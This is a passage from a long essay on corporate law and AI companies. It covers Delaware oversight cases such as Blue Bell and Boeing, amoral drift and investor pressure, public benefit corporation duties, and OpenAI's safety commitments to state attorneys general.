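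The ban on knowingly breaking the law for profit makes regulation more effective than fines alone would make it. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. A company with billions of dollars in revenue could easily afford that, but its directors could not lawfully decide to violate the framework and pay the penalty.

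The rule applies only to violations that directors know about, and only where there is a law to violate. The duty of oversight partly addresses the first limit, because it stops directors from protecting themselves by never asking whether the company is breaking the law.

### What Blue Bell's board did not know

The duty is named after Caremark International, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. The Delaware Supreme Court later confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* that directors breach the duty only if they set up no reporting system at all or consciously ignore the one they have.

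Blue Bell Creameries, the company in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, made only ice cream, and unsafe food was by far its greatest danger. In the year before the deaths, its managers received ten reports of listeria, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. The stockholder who sued alleged that none of these reports reached the board, whose minutes never mentioned them. The company pointed out that it had complied with food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. Strine, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected this defense because the board had no committee on food safety and no regular time for discussing it.

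Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the court's ruling revived claims that the directors failed to monitor "mission critical" issues, meaning those on which the whole business depends.

Blue Bell became the first oversight case to go to trial, in early 2026. One executive testified that the company found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the then chief executive stopped further testing and sold them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) reported that the directors' testimony about their reporting system had surprised the court, but described a ruling in their favour as still highly probable because bad faith is hard to prove.

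### Boeing's board, before and after

Judge Morgan Zurn ruled twice on oversight claims against Boeing's directors, which allows a rare comparison. The earlier case, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), followed the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not regularly discuss it. Managers had no set procedure for bringing safety problems to the directors.

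Zurn held that these facts, if true, could amount to a breach. She also let stockholders pursue the claim that directors ignored safety warnings after the first crash, when they still had a chance to prevent the second (The D&O Diary, *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion*, 2021). She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers.

The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. This was about 1% of what the crashes had cost the company by 2020. The changes to the board may have mattered more. According to *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), Boeing agreed to create an independent board committee on aerospace safety and a safety organisation reporting to it. Boeing also agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise and to separate the jobs of chief executive and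 board chair.

The new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Directors heard that experienced workers had left during the pandemic and that parts from Spirit AeroSystems, which made about 70% of each 737 MAX, were arriving with defects. In October 2023 the board approved a $100 million investment to help Spirit with its finances and operations.

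On 5 January 2024 a panel called a door plug flew off a nearly new 737 at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed four bolts so they could replace faulty rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back. A federal audit then identified 97 alleged breaches of regulations at Boeing and Spirit.

Stockholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. She found that the complaint itself described "a board that was attentive to safety". The plaintiffs had treated dozens of internal reports as warnings that the directors ignored. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, partners at the firm that defended Boeing and its directors, write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that the judge agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". The plaintiffs had also argued that the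 production targets were too fast to be safe, but by their own account Boeing had delayed or adjusted those targets as conditions changed.

The two rulings are good evidence that stockholders can push a for-profit board to take safety seriously, because the stockholders' first lawsuit created the committee that impressed the judge in the second. They are much weaker evidence that the committee made the aircraft safe, because the judge had to decide whether the directors had tried in good faith, and directors who read every report can still accept too much risk.

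### Where the duty of oversight stops

Directors face the greatest risk of liability when they ignore a warning that the company is breaking the law. When dismissing the door-plug case, Zurn quoted an earlier opinion that "business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white". A judge can determine whether the board knew that nobody was carrying out an inspection required by a regulator. Without a legal requirement, the judge would have to decide how much inspection a sensible company pays for, and under the business judgment rule, judges are supposed to leave that decision to the board.

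The earlier opinion concerned SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into customers' systems, including those of government agencies. The judge dismissed the stockholders' claims in 2022. He observed that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case in which it might happen. In 2009, another Delaware judge had rejected similar claims over Citigroup's losses on risky mortgages.

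Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* reports that the court treated many of the warnings about Boeing's factory as ordinary safety-related business risks rather than legal compliance risks, even though aircraft safety is heavily regulated. A company working on a new technology with few binding rules would face even fewer legal compliance risks for its board to miss.

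Other recent decisions mostly follow the same division. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes a September 2025 ruling that let claims about a drug maker's compliance proceed. Hanley's *Board Oversight Failures Over Alleged Workplace Sexual Misconduct* describes a January 2026 ruling in which another judge allowed claims that directors of eXp World Holdings, a property brokerage, had failed to respond to allegations of sexual misconduct. But oversight claims do not cover failed investments or wrongdoing at other companies, according to Sidley's account of another 2026 case in *Caremark Claims Limited* (2026).

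In March 2025, Delaware's legislature also made such claims harder to prepare. Stockholders usually build an oversight case from documents they have a right to inspect, and the change limited that right mainly to formal records, such as minutes and board papers. It did not change the duty of oversight. Stockholders could still bring a claim like the Blue Bell one, which relied heavily on what was missing from the minutes, but they would now find it harder to uncover a warning that managers discussed only in their own emails.

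### What investors stand to lose

Directors rarely pay for poor oversight themselves, so the case for trusting them depends largely on what investors want. Investors in Blue Bell and Boeing would have been better off if the boards had spent more on prevention. According to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, Blue Bell had to recall all its products, halt production at every plant and lay off more than a third of its staff. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation. After the door-plug accident, regulators froze its planned expansion of 737 MAX production and effectively capped output at 38 aircraft a month.

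Long-term investors have a further reason to want caution. A trader who plans to sell next year may gain from a shortcut that causes harm in ten years, when a pension fund may still own the shares. This difference matters most for dangers that outsiders cannot see, because a visible danger lowers the share price immediately and the trader loses money too. Pension funds led the suits against Boeing's directors in both cases, but they sued after the accidents. It is harder to find out what they asked of the board while production was rising and the shares were doing well.

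Supporters of investor control add that boards free to override their investors can also do harm. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by Fried and Reiter, describes this danger at two companies.

### Investors who own a share of everything

Most large investors spread their money across hundreds of companies, so they lose when one company profits by damaging the others. This gives them a financial reason to oppose some of the harm a company does to outsiders, even when that company would never have to pay for it.

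Suppose a factory could earn an extra $100 million by using a dirtier process that costs other listed companies $300 million. A founder who owns 14% of the factory's company and no other shares would gain $14 million. A fund that owns 5% of every listed company would gain $5 million on the factory's company and lose $15 million on the others, so it would want the cleaner process.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the stockholder James McRitchie tried to turn this into a legal duty. He pointed out that institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares and that most such investors are diversified. He cited 2021 press reports, based on leaked internal documents, that Meta's own research had found Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The reports also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, had refused changes that would have made Facebook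 less angry but reduced engagement. McRitchie compared the company's $5 billion of safety spending with the $44 billion it spent buying back its own shares in 2021. He argued that if directors owe duties to "stockholders", and stockholders own shares in companies across the economy, then directors must consider how their decisions affect the whole economy.

Laster accepted that external harm is "a serious concern", but held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in the directors' own company. He relied partly on *Revlon*. Many of the noteholders Revlon's board tried to help were probably also stockholders, but the Supreme Court considered only their interests as owners of Revlon shares. Laster reasoned that if directors could not consider even stockholders' interests in their notes, they had no duty to consider stockholders' investments in the rest of the economy.

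He also doubted that the proposed duty would work well. Different funds hold different investments, so a board could not know whose portfolio to serve. Serving a portfolio can also harm the public. For example, two airlines with the same owners could raise those owners' returns by competing less and charging passengers more. The legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock call this kind of harm the "dark side" of managing companies for diversified investors.

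The factory example has a similar weakness. If most of the $300 million fell on local families and only $50 million on listed companies, the fund would gain $5 million and lose $2.5 million, giving it the same financial interest in pollution as the founder. Diversified ownership gives investors a reason to protect people only to the extent that harming them lowers share values. Investors would have some reason to prevent a disaster large enough to damage the whole economy, but much less reason to prevent a product from harming teenagers' mental health.

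Laster's last reason was political. Delaware is a small state that attracts companies with a flexible legal framework, and companies that disliked a strict rule on external harm could incorporate elsewhere. He thought regulation was the right remedy and company law "the wrong tool for the job".

Laster did not forbid boards from choosing to reduce harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agrees with the result, but warns that the opinion's broad wording might make people doubt that boards have this freedom. Some scholars whom Laster discusses argue that the business judgment rule would protect directors who took their investors' wider holdings into account, if they could give a credible reason.

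### Britain and other American states

British law more explicitly requires directors to consider outsiders. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires them to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, normally its shareholders, and in doing so to consider long-term consequences, employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment. Outsiders still cannot enforce the duty. ClientEarth, an environmental group that had bought a few shares in Shell, tried to sue the oil company's directors over their climate strategy, but in 2023 the High Court refused to let the case continue. More than 30 American states have "constituency statutes", which generally allow but do not oblige directors to weigh the interests of employees, customers and communities. Many of these laws date from the takeover battles of the 1980s and gave boards another reason to reject a bid.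 Delaware has no such statute for ordinary corporations. Neither section 172 nor the constituency statutes require a board to spend much on protecting people its product might hurt.

### A lawful risk to outsiders

This view is hardest to defend when a lawful product could do enormous harm to people who never bought it. In the earlier example of such a product, a delay would have cost stockholders about $10 billion more than it saved them. The directors of an ordinary corporation could probably still choose to wait. They could say that the estimates were uncertain, that an accident might bring ruinous regulation, or that customers would value a careful company, and a court would not check their calculations.

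The directors would have to believe those reasons, though. If they agreed with the estimates and knew that the delay would make the company less valuable, they could not honestly defend the delay as good for stockholders. If they said openly that they were giving up $10 billion to protect the public, they would be in the same position as Ford and the owners of craigslist. The law therefore protects caution more when the danger to the company is unclear than when directors are sure that only outsiders will benefit.

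Directors who wanted to release the product would have no such difficulty. The release would break no law, and a board that had received regular reports on the danger would have met its duty of oversight. After the Meta ruling, the directors would owe no extra duty to stockholders who also held shares in companies that an accident might ruin. Stockholders could vote to replace a board that protected the public at the company's expense, but they could not successfully sue a board for failing to do so.

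Founders who dislike that result can change it in advance. Laster drafted sample charter provisions that would, for instance, limit a company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the economy as a whole. He noted that directors' duties would then change to match. A public benefit corporation is a ready-made version of the same idea. But these options alter a for-profit board's ordinary duties, and founders who think they need one have already conceded that the freedom to be careful under ordinary duties may not be enough.

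## The case that money and staff decide, whatever the duties say

A founder who rewrites a company's legal duties still needs other people's money, labour and computers. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to a November filing that Lévesque cites. A company that spends more than it earns has to keep persuading investors to fund it.

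Some people conclude that a board's legal powers matter less than other people's ability to withhold what the company needs. A board can lawfully vote to delay a product for six months, but investors can then decline to invest more, engineers can take jobs with a rival, and a cloud provider can offer its newest chips to someone else. They can do this without a vote or a lawsuit, and directors who expect it may never propose the delay.

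### Amoral drift

The best-known account of how this happens is Hart and Zingales (2017), *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They point out that people who pay extra for an electric car probably also want the companies they own to pollute less, even if their shares lose some value. The two economists, who later signed the coalition's letter about OpenAI, use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of market pressure to make companies give up such commitments.

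Suppose a company's shares are worth $10 each while it follows a careful policy. A harmful policy would raise them to $11.20, but it would do $3 of harm to outsiders for every share. The stockholders give harm to others half the weight they give their own money, so they count the $3 as $1.50. In a vote, each of them would choose the careful policy if

*extra value per share < weight on harm × harm per share.*

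Here $1.20 is less than $1.50, so the careful policy would win. Now a bidder who cares only about money offers $11 a share, $1 more than the current price, and plans to adopt the harmful policy. A stockholder whose decision settled the matter would refuse, because $1.50 is more than the extra $1.

But suppose there are a million stockholders, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds. In Hart and Zingales's model, people count harm only to the extent that they feel responsible for it, so each stockholder counts the $1.50 as a tiny fraction of a cent. The bidder also announces that anyone who hasn't sold when the bid succeeds will have to give up their shares for $10.50. A stockholder who expects the bid to succeed sells because $11 is more than $10.50. One who expects it to fail also sells, because they can take the $11 and buy the share back for $10. The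 bid succeeds, even though every stockholder would have voted against the harmful policy.

Directors who see this coming can protect themselves by adopting the harmful policy first. Once the shares trade at $11.20, nobody can profit by buying the company to run it harmfully. The public then suffers the same harm as if a bid had succeeded.

Market pressure doesn't work the same way in reverse. A rich idealist who wanted to restore the careful policy would have to pay $11.20 for shares that would then be worth $10. Hart and Zingales assume that the idealist would get no lasting satisfaction from the good deed to offset the $1.20 loss. The result depends heavily on that assumption. They acknowledge that in an earlier model by the economist David Baron, where people enjoy doing good, idealists buy harmful companies and clean them up.

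Hart and Zingales also say that this kind of takeover is "a thing of the past" in the United States. Delaware's courts have made it hard for a bidder to force out the remaining stockholders at a much lower price. Poison pills, like the one at craigslist, in effect make a bidder win a vote first, and the stockholders in the example would vote no. Hart and Zingales think the drift may continue anyway, because many directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise share value. The Delaware cases suggest that this belief is closer to the truth than Hart and Zingales allow, at least for directors of an ordinary corporation. If most directors act on it, a company can drift without any threat of a takeover.

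Investors do not always push in that direction. In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales describe a sharp increase in stockholder campaigns on environmental and social issues. In some of these campaigns, stockholders asked companies to do things that might lower their market value. Many companies have since retreated from their environmental and social commitments after a political backlash.

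### Staff and suppliers who share the profits

Until AI companies list their shares, they have no dispersed stockholders for a bidder to exploit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from stockholders but left them exposed to pressure from staff and suppliers. It calls employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" when they own a large claim on future profits and could cripple the company by leaving.

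Start-ups create superstakeholders by paying partly in shares. They do this because skilled AI researchers and computing power are scarce and expensive, while young companies are short of cash and banks seldom lend to them. Owning shares changes what employees want. Suppose an engineer owns shares worth $2 million. A cautious plan would keep them at that value, while a fast release has an even chance of raising them to $6 million or making them worthless. The fast release is worth $3 million on average, and if it fails the engineer can soon find another well-paid job. An engineer paid only a salary would gain nothing from the fast release and might lose their job if it failed.

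The sums involved are large. In February 2024 OpenAI's employees could sell shares to Thrive Capital, an investment firm, at a price that valued the company at $80 billion. It had been valued at $29 billion a year earlier, so the shares had nearly tripled in value.

Microsoft had a different kind of hold over OpenAI because it supplied computing power. It had invested about $13 billion, and observers believed that a substantial part of this was credits for its own cloud computing service. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Google and Amazon, which also run large cloud businesses, have invested heavily in Anthropic.

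A supplier's threat to switch off the computers is hard to believe, because doing so would wreck its own investment and might break a contract. A cloud company could more easily delay extra capacity, or reserve its newest chips for a customer that releases products faster. Microsoft also had a reason beyond its stake to care about OpenAI's plans, because its own share price moved on news about the start-up.

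The chapter's main example is OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023, but its account of what happened is, by its own admission, speculative. Its argument is also stronger for suppliers than for staff. A cloud company has little reason to prefer safety to sales, whereas many researchers joined AI companies because they were worried about AI. Former employees signed the letters opposing OpenAI's restructuring, and others had left to found Anthropic. Employees can therefore use their power to resign to support a company's mission as well as its share price. Paying them in shares makes it more expensive to use that power to slow the company down.

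Companies could try to reduce this cost by tying employees' shares to safety results, but such awards usually pay out after about three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. Whoever measured safety would also control everyone's pay. Companies could instead pay employees in cash, raised by selling a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, but few lenders would want such a bond. The chapter concludes that amoral drift may be inevitable in AI companies.

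### What directors gain by serving stockholders

Directors also have their own interests. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, announced that its members would run their companies for the benefit of all stakeholders, meaning workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as stockholders. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, the Harvard law professors Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) surveyed the companies that had joined and found that most chief executives had signed without asking their boards. The professors infer that the executives did not expect to change much.

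Bebchuk and Tallarita expect directors to behave in the same way, largely because of how companies pay and choose them. In 2018 the median outside director of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, received $105,000 in cash and about $167,000 in shares. Boeing, whose 737 MAX first crashed that year, paid its directors an average of $144,000 in cash and $180,000 in shares. Bebchuk and Tallarita read the pay disclosures of twenty companies, including Boeing, and found that none mentioned the interests of other stakeholders as a reason for paying directors more or less.

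Directors also want to keep their seats and win others. In 1990 Pennsylvania gave companies new defences against takeovers but let them opt out. A study that Bebchuk and Tallarita cite found that outside directors who gave up some or all of these defences were three times as likely to gain another directorship within three years as those who kept them all. Another study estimated that a contested board election costs the median sitting director between $1.3 million and $2.9 million in future income. Poor returns to stockholders make such contests more likely. Workers, customers and neighbours cannot vote to keep a director who protects them at the stockholders' expense.

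The constituency statutes described earlier offer a way to test this, because they allow directors to consider groups other than shareholders when selling a company. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2020) examined 105 sales of listed companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, in 18 states with such laws. Private equity firms buy companies to earn a high return, and employees often fear that the new owners will cut jobs.

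In 95% of the sales, the directors and executives negotiated no limit on the buyer's freedom to fire people. In the few deals that did include a limit, the employees had no right to enforce it. Some buyers made vague promises to keep the headquarters in place or continue local donations. The same negotiators obtained large gains for stockholders, and often extra payments or continued employment for themselves. The most recent deals were no better for workers, despite the talk about stakeholders.

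Bebchuk and colleagues concluded that directors had no incentive to bargain for anyone other than stockholders. They judged four other explanations unlikely: that directors found the statutes unclear, feared Delaware's *Revlon* rule, needed stockholders to approve the sale, or shared a belief in putting stockholders first.

A sale is a harsh test of whether directors will protect workers, because departing stockholders gain nothing from a loyal workforce and every promise to workers may lower the price they receive. The results are therefore strong evidence that directors seldom spend stockholders' money on other people merely because the law allows it. They are much weaker evidence of how a board acts when it expects to stay in business and pay for its own accidents. The laws involved also only permit directors to consider other people's interests, while a public benefit corporation's directors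 must consider them.

Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument also depends on stockholders choosing the directors. They write that the bias towards stockholders will remain unless companies make major changes to how they appoint directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have made such a change. A nonprofit appoints all of OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's, so those directors have less reason to fear an investor's vote. Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that companies could give every affected group a vote, because nobody could say how many seats customers or suppliers deserve. Letting one body with a mission appoint directors avoids that difficulty, though the company still depends on its investors, staff and suppliers.

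William Savitt, of the law firm Wachtell Lipton, and Aneil Kovvali, a legal scholar, replied in *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021). They report from their own work that business leaders have to focus too heavily on share prices and quarterly earnings, which harms both their businesses and society. They accept that a broader purpose will not solve every problem, but say "doing nothing" should not be an option. In an earlier memo, *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Savitt's firm accused Bebchuk of relying on "cherry-picked data".

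The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. If business leaders feel forced to watch the share price, the pressure Bebchuk and Tallarita describe is real, and the dispute is about whether a broader purpose would relieve it. Savitt and Kovvali may be right that directors would act differently if everyone stopped telling them that only the share price matters. But the 105 sales give little sign of this, even though the statutes already allowed directors to consider people other than shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita want governments to act, so it is unfair to accuse them of doing nothing.

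### Rules from outside the company

Bebchuk and Tallarita think the best way to protect people from companies is to make harming them more expensive, through labour laws, consumer protection and taxes on pollution. In the takeover example, a tax of more than $1.20 a share on the harmful policy would make the careful one more profitable. That would remove the bidder's reason for the takeover and any director's reason for adopting the harmful policy first. The tax would work regardless of who had elected the board or what its members believed.

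If the possible harm is greater than a company could pay for, governments would need rules that apply before a release. Tallarita reached a similar conclusion about AI in a 2023 article that the *Harvard Law Review* chapter quotes. He compared the problem to controlling nuclear and biological hazards and wrote that government has an "inevitable role in AI safety".

Outside rules also help a careful company that faces a careless rival. Hart and Zingales describe a market with two sellers, one of which has already chosen a cheaper and more harmful method. If the other refuses to copy it, the harmful seller may take the whole market and do all the damage itself. A board with a duty to humanity would face the same dilemma, but a law can bind both companies, at least if they are in the same country. In Hart and Zingales's analysis, competition can also make the harmful method easier to refuse,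 because when rivals have already driven prices very low, the method earns little profit and stockholders give up less by refusing it.

One objection is that legislatures are slow. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few months Microsoft had invested $10 billion in the company. California did not pass SB 53 until 2025. Hart and Zingales add that some duties are hard to write into a regulation, such as a duty to treat workers with dignity. A rule about dangers that nobody has yet seen in an AI model would be at least as hard to draft.

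Companies also try to influence the rules, as OpenAI did when it supported the Illinois bill to limit developers' liability. This is awkward for people who believe that money decides what companies do, because the same money can help shape the law. Kovvali (2023), in *Stark Choices for Corporate Reform*, sees this as a reason to reform companies from within, since better-governed companies might stop resisting new regulation or even support it. Bebchuk and Tallarita instead fear that promises of good behaviour will persuade the public that regulation is unnecessary.

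Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois bill fits Kovvali's theory, although one bill cannot show that the company's legal form was the reason. *The Perils of Reforming Corporate Law to Favor Stakeholders* (2023) responds to Kovvali that even if politics does block regulation, nothing shows that changes inside companies would protect people equally well.

### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement between the three views is about facts. A duty to a mission can restrain a board only if someone enforces it or the directors choose to honour it. If attorneys general and courts almost never step in, nonprofit directors have much the same freedom as directors of an ordinary company, and the case for the mission duty must rest on their character and on the weaker profit motive. A few successful challenges to ordinary safety decisions, rather than to the sale of a whole hospital, would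 make that case much stronger.

Investors bargain hard for board seats and a larger share of the profits, which suggests they expect these rights to have some effect on what boards decide. But if companies would make the same choices without those rights, founders who carefully limit them are wasting their effort. The choices could be the same because investors want safety anyway, as defenders of for-profit boards believe, or because a company that needs money will please its investors even when they have no formal power.

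Boards that openly defy their investors offer a more direct test. People who think money and staff decide would expect such a board to back down or lose the funding and employees it needs. They would have to explain any board that defied its investors on a matter worth billions and kept its funding and employees.

Finally, all three views depend on whether pressure for profit makes products and workplaces less safe. If accidents cost investors enough, for-profit companies should have safety records about as good as nonprofits'. Advocates of a mission duty would expect their records to be worse, especially where customers cannot judge the danger or the victims are not customers.

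## Can anyone enforce a duty to put safety first?

If nobody can enforce a legal duty, compliance depends on the conscience of the people who owe it. The public can almost never sue over a board's duties, so enforcement depends largely on who else can go to court and whether they would want to. For AI companies, the two most important arrangements are Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, which covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the promises OpenAI made to California and Delaware in October 2025.

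### How Delaware's balancing duty works

Section 365 of the Delaware Code imposes the balancing duty on a public benefit corporation's directors and protects them from most claims that they got the balance wrong.

The people whose interests directors must weigh have no claim of their own. Under section 365(b), a director owes no duty to anyone merely because they would gain from the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. For example, the board of a chemical company must weigh the interests of families living near its plant, but the families cannot sue the directors for ignoring those interests.

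The same subsection treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If the board of the $400 billion company in the earlier example studied the risk and voted for the $12 billion delay, it would pass this test. It would probably also pass if it studied the risk and voted for release, since many sensible people would approve a lawful product with a 99% chance of causing no accident. The balancing duty therefore permits directors to put safety first but does not require it.

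Section 365(c) makes it easier for directors to count as disinterested, because owning the company's shares is not a conflict by itself unless it would be one in an ordinary corporation. In the example, a chief executive who owned 1% of the company stood to lose up to $120 million from the delay, but that shareholding alone would probably not disqualify them from voting on the delay as a director. The section also lets a company excuse directors from paying damages for failing to meet the balancing requirement, as long as they had no conflict of interest and the charter does not provide otherwise.

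Cautious directors get the same protection. Henry Ford lost his case partly because he openly put the public ahead of his stockholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation can say openly that they gave up $10 billion to protect the public. A stockholder who sued them would have to show that no sensible person would have agreed with the decision, or that the directors were uninformed or conflicted.

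Section 366 also requires the company to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the relevant facts, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The board chooses the objectives and standards, and it can keep the statement private unless the charter or bylaws require publication.

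### The MPower case

In July 2026 a Delaware judge applied these rules to a company that had handed control to its lenders. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) calls the ruling the first written decision on directors' duties when control of a public benefit corporation changes hands.

MPower Financing lends money to international students who want to study in the United States. In January 2025 it was struggling to hold the $17 million in cash that its loan agreements required. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, had already lent it nearly $109 million and owned about a quarter of its shares. They offered $20 million more, on terms that would turn the old debt into shares. The final price was $2.25 a share, down from $15.50 in the company's last funding round, in 2021. The funds would end up with nearly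 85% of the company, the right to appoint seven directors, and a veto over mergers, new borrowing, and the hiring and firing of managers.

Three independent directors considered the offer with the help of their own lawyers and financial adviser. Stockholders with more than half the shares wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote. The three directors approved the deal without a vote, and a group of stockholders sued.

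Under the *Revlon* rule, the board of an ordinary corporation that sells control must try to get the best price for its stockholders. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Cook (2026) held that this duty does not bind the directors of a public benefit corporation, because it would stop them from weighing the interests of anyone other than stockholders. Such a board could therefore accept a lower bid from a buyer who promised to handle a dangerous product more carefully.

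Cook left open whether courts should examine these deals more closely than ordinary decisions and ask whether the directors struck a reasonable balance. He did not need to decide, because the stockholders had failed to overcome the protection that section 365(b) gives directors. They conceded that the three directors had no conflict and had not been grossly negligent. They complained that the directors should have searched harder for a better deal, but this complaint concerned only the stockholders' own money. They later argued that the directors had never balanced anything, but offered no facts to support this. Cook pointed out that they could have asked for the company's records before suing and had chosen not to.

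The ruling therefore gives no example of a bad balance, but it suggests how a lawsuit over safety might begin. Cook wrote that plaintiffs who accuse such a board of failing to inform itself reasonably must address the people affected and the public benefit, as well as stockholders' returns. A board that approved a lawful product without asking how it might affect outsiders could be vulnerable to this claim, whereas the oversight duty in an ordinary corporation mostly concerns breaches of the law. However, the board could protect itself fairly easily by commissioning and reading a report on the danger, even if it then released the product.

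The decision also protected investors. The stockholders had accused the two funds of helping the directors breach their duties. Cook dismissed that claim too, reasoning that section 365(b) treats protected directors as having met their duties, so there was no breach to assist. An investor who pressed a public benefit corporation to release a product early would have the same defence, provided the directors' decision passed the statutory test. Cook added that a director does not have a conflict merely because an investor with an interest in the deal appointed them.

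### Who would want to sue

A stockholder in an ordinary corporation can usually bring a derivative suit however few shares they own. But under Section 367, plaintiffs suing over the balancing duty must together own at least 2% of the company on the day they sue. OpenAI's board chair valued the nonprofit's 26% stake at about $130 billion when the company restructured (Taylor 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*), so the whole company was worth about $500 billion and 2% of it about $10 billion. Microsoft could sue alone, and employees could perhaps reach 2% by combining their shares, but hardly any individual could.

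The threshold falls when a company lists its shares on a stock exchange, because plaintiffs then need only $2 million worth of shares if that is less than 2%. In a September update on OpenAI's promises, Not For Private Gain (2026) cited reports that the company planned to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing may increase the pressure for profit, but it would also make it possible for a well-funded campaign group to sue. To bring a derivative suit, the group would generally need to have owned its shares when the board made the disputed decision, so it would have to buy them before it knew there was anything to challenge.

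Most stockholders who qualify to sue would lose money if they won. In the $400 billion example, the delay left stockholders about $10 billion worse off overall. An investor with 2% of the shares would lose about $200 million, on top of legal fees. After a listing, an investor with $2 million worth of shares would lose only about $50,000, which a campaign group might consider worth paying.

Nobody owns a nonprofit, so the state attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcing its directors' duties. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". An attorney general loses no money when a company delays a product. Donors and beneficiaries can rarely sue, although Sibley Hospital's patients were able to.

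Charity offices, however, may not have enough staff or expertise to supervise an AI company. Delaware's attorney general hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to help examine OpenAI's restructuring, and the review took more than a year. California's attorney general also used advisers. Using advisers is reasonable for such a large and unusual transaction and doesn't prove that either office is short of staff. But an office that needs outside help and a year to review one deal would find it very hard to check a company's continual decisions about testing and release.

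### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

The two attorneys general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring after the company accepted about 20 conditions. The most important, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is that the new company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

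This rule is much stricter than the balancing duty, because OpenAI's directors could not lawfully consider the stockholders' loss from the $12 billion delay. They could still vote for release if they thought it was better for humanity, perhaps because they doubted the estimates or feared a less careful rival.

The rule may also leave OpenAI's directors more exposed in court. Section 365(b) protects decisions that involve the balancing duty, but it may not cover issues on which the company's charter forbids balancing. If it does not, a plaintiff could argue that the directors considered money when they were not allowed to, and the directors could not defend themselves simply by saying that a sensible person might have agreed with them.

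OpenAI also agreed to keep its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as part of the nonprofit's board. The committee can require safety measures and stop the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

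The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Not For Private Gain pointed out in its November 2025 statement that other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. They may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the nonprofit voted its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. The nonprofit would choose the replacement for any director removed this way.

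California can take a dispute over the agreement to the San Francisco Superior Court, although the agreement sets no penalty for breaking it. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also act against the nonprofit's own directors, for instance if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, or if the nonprofit kept company directors who were undermining the mission. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, told reporters when she announced the result that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

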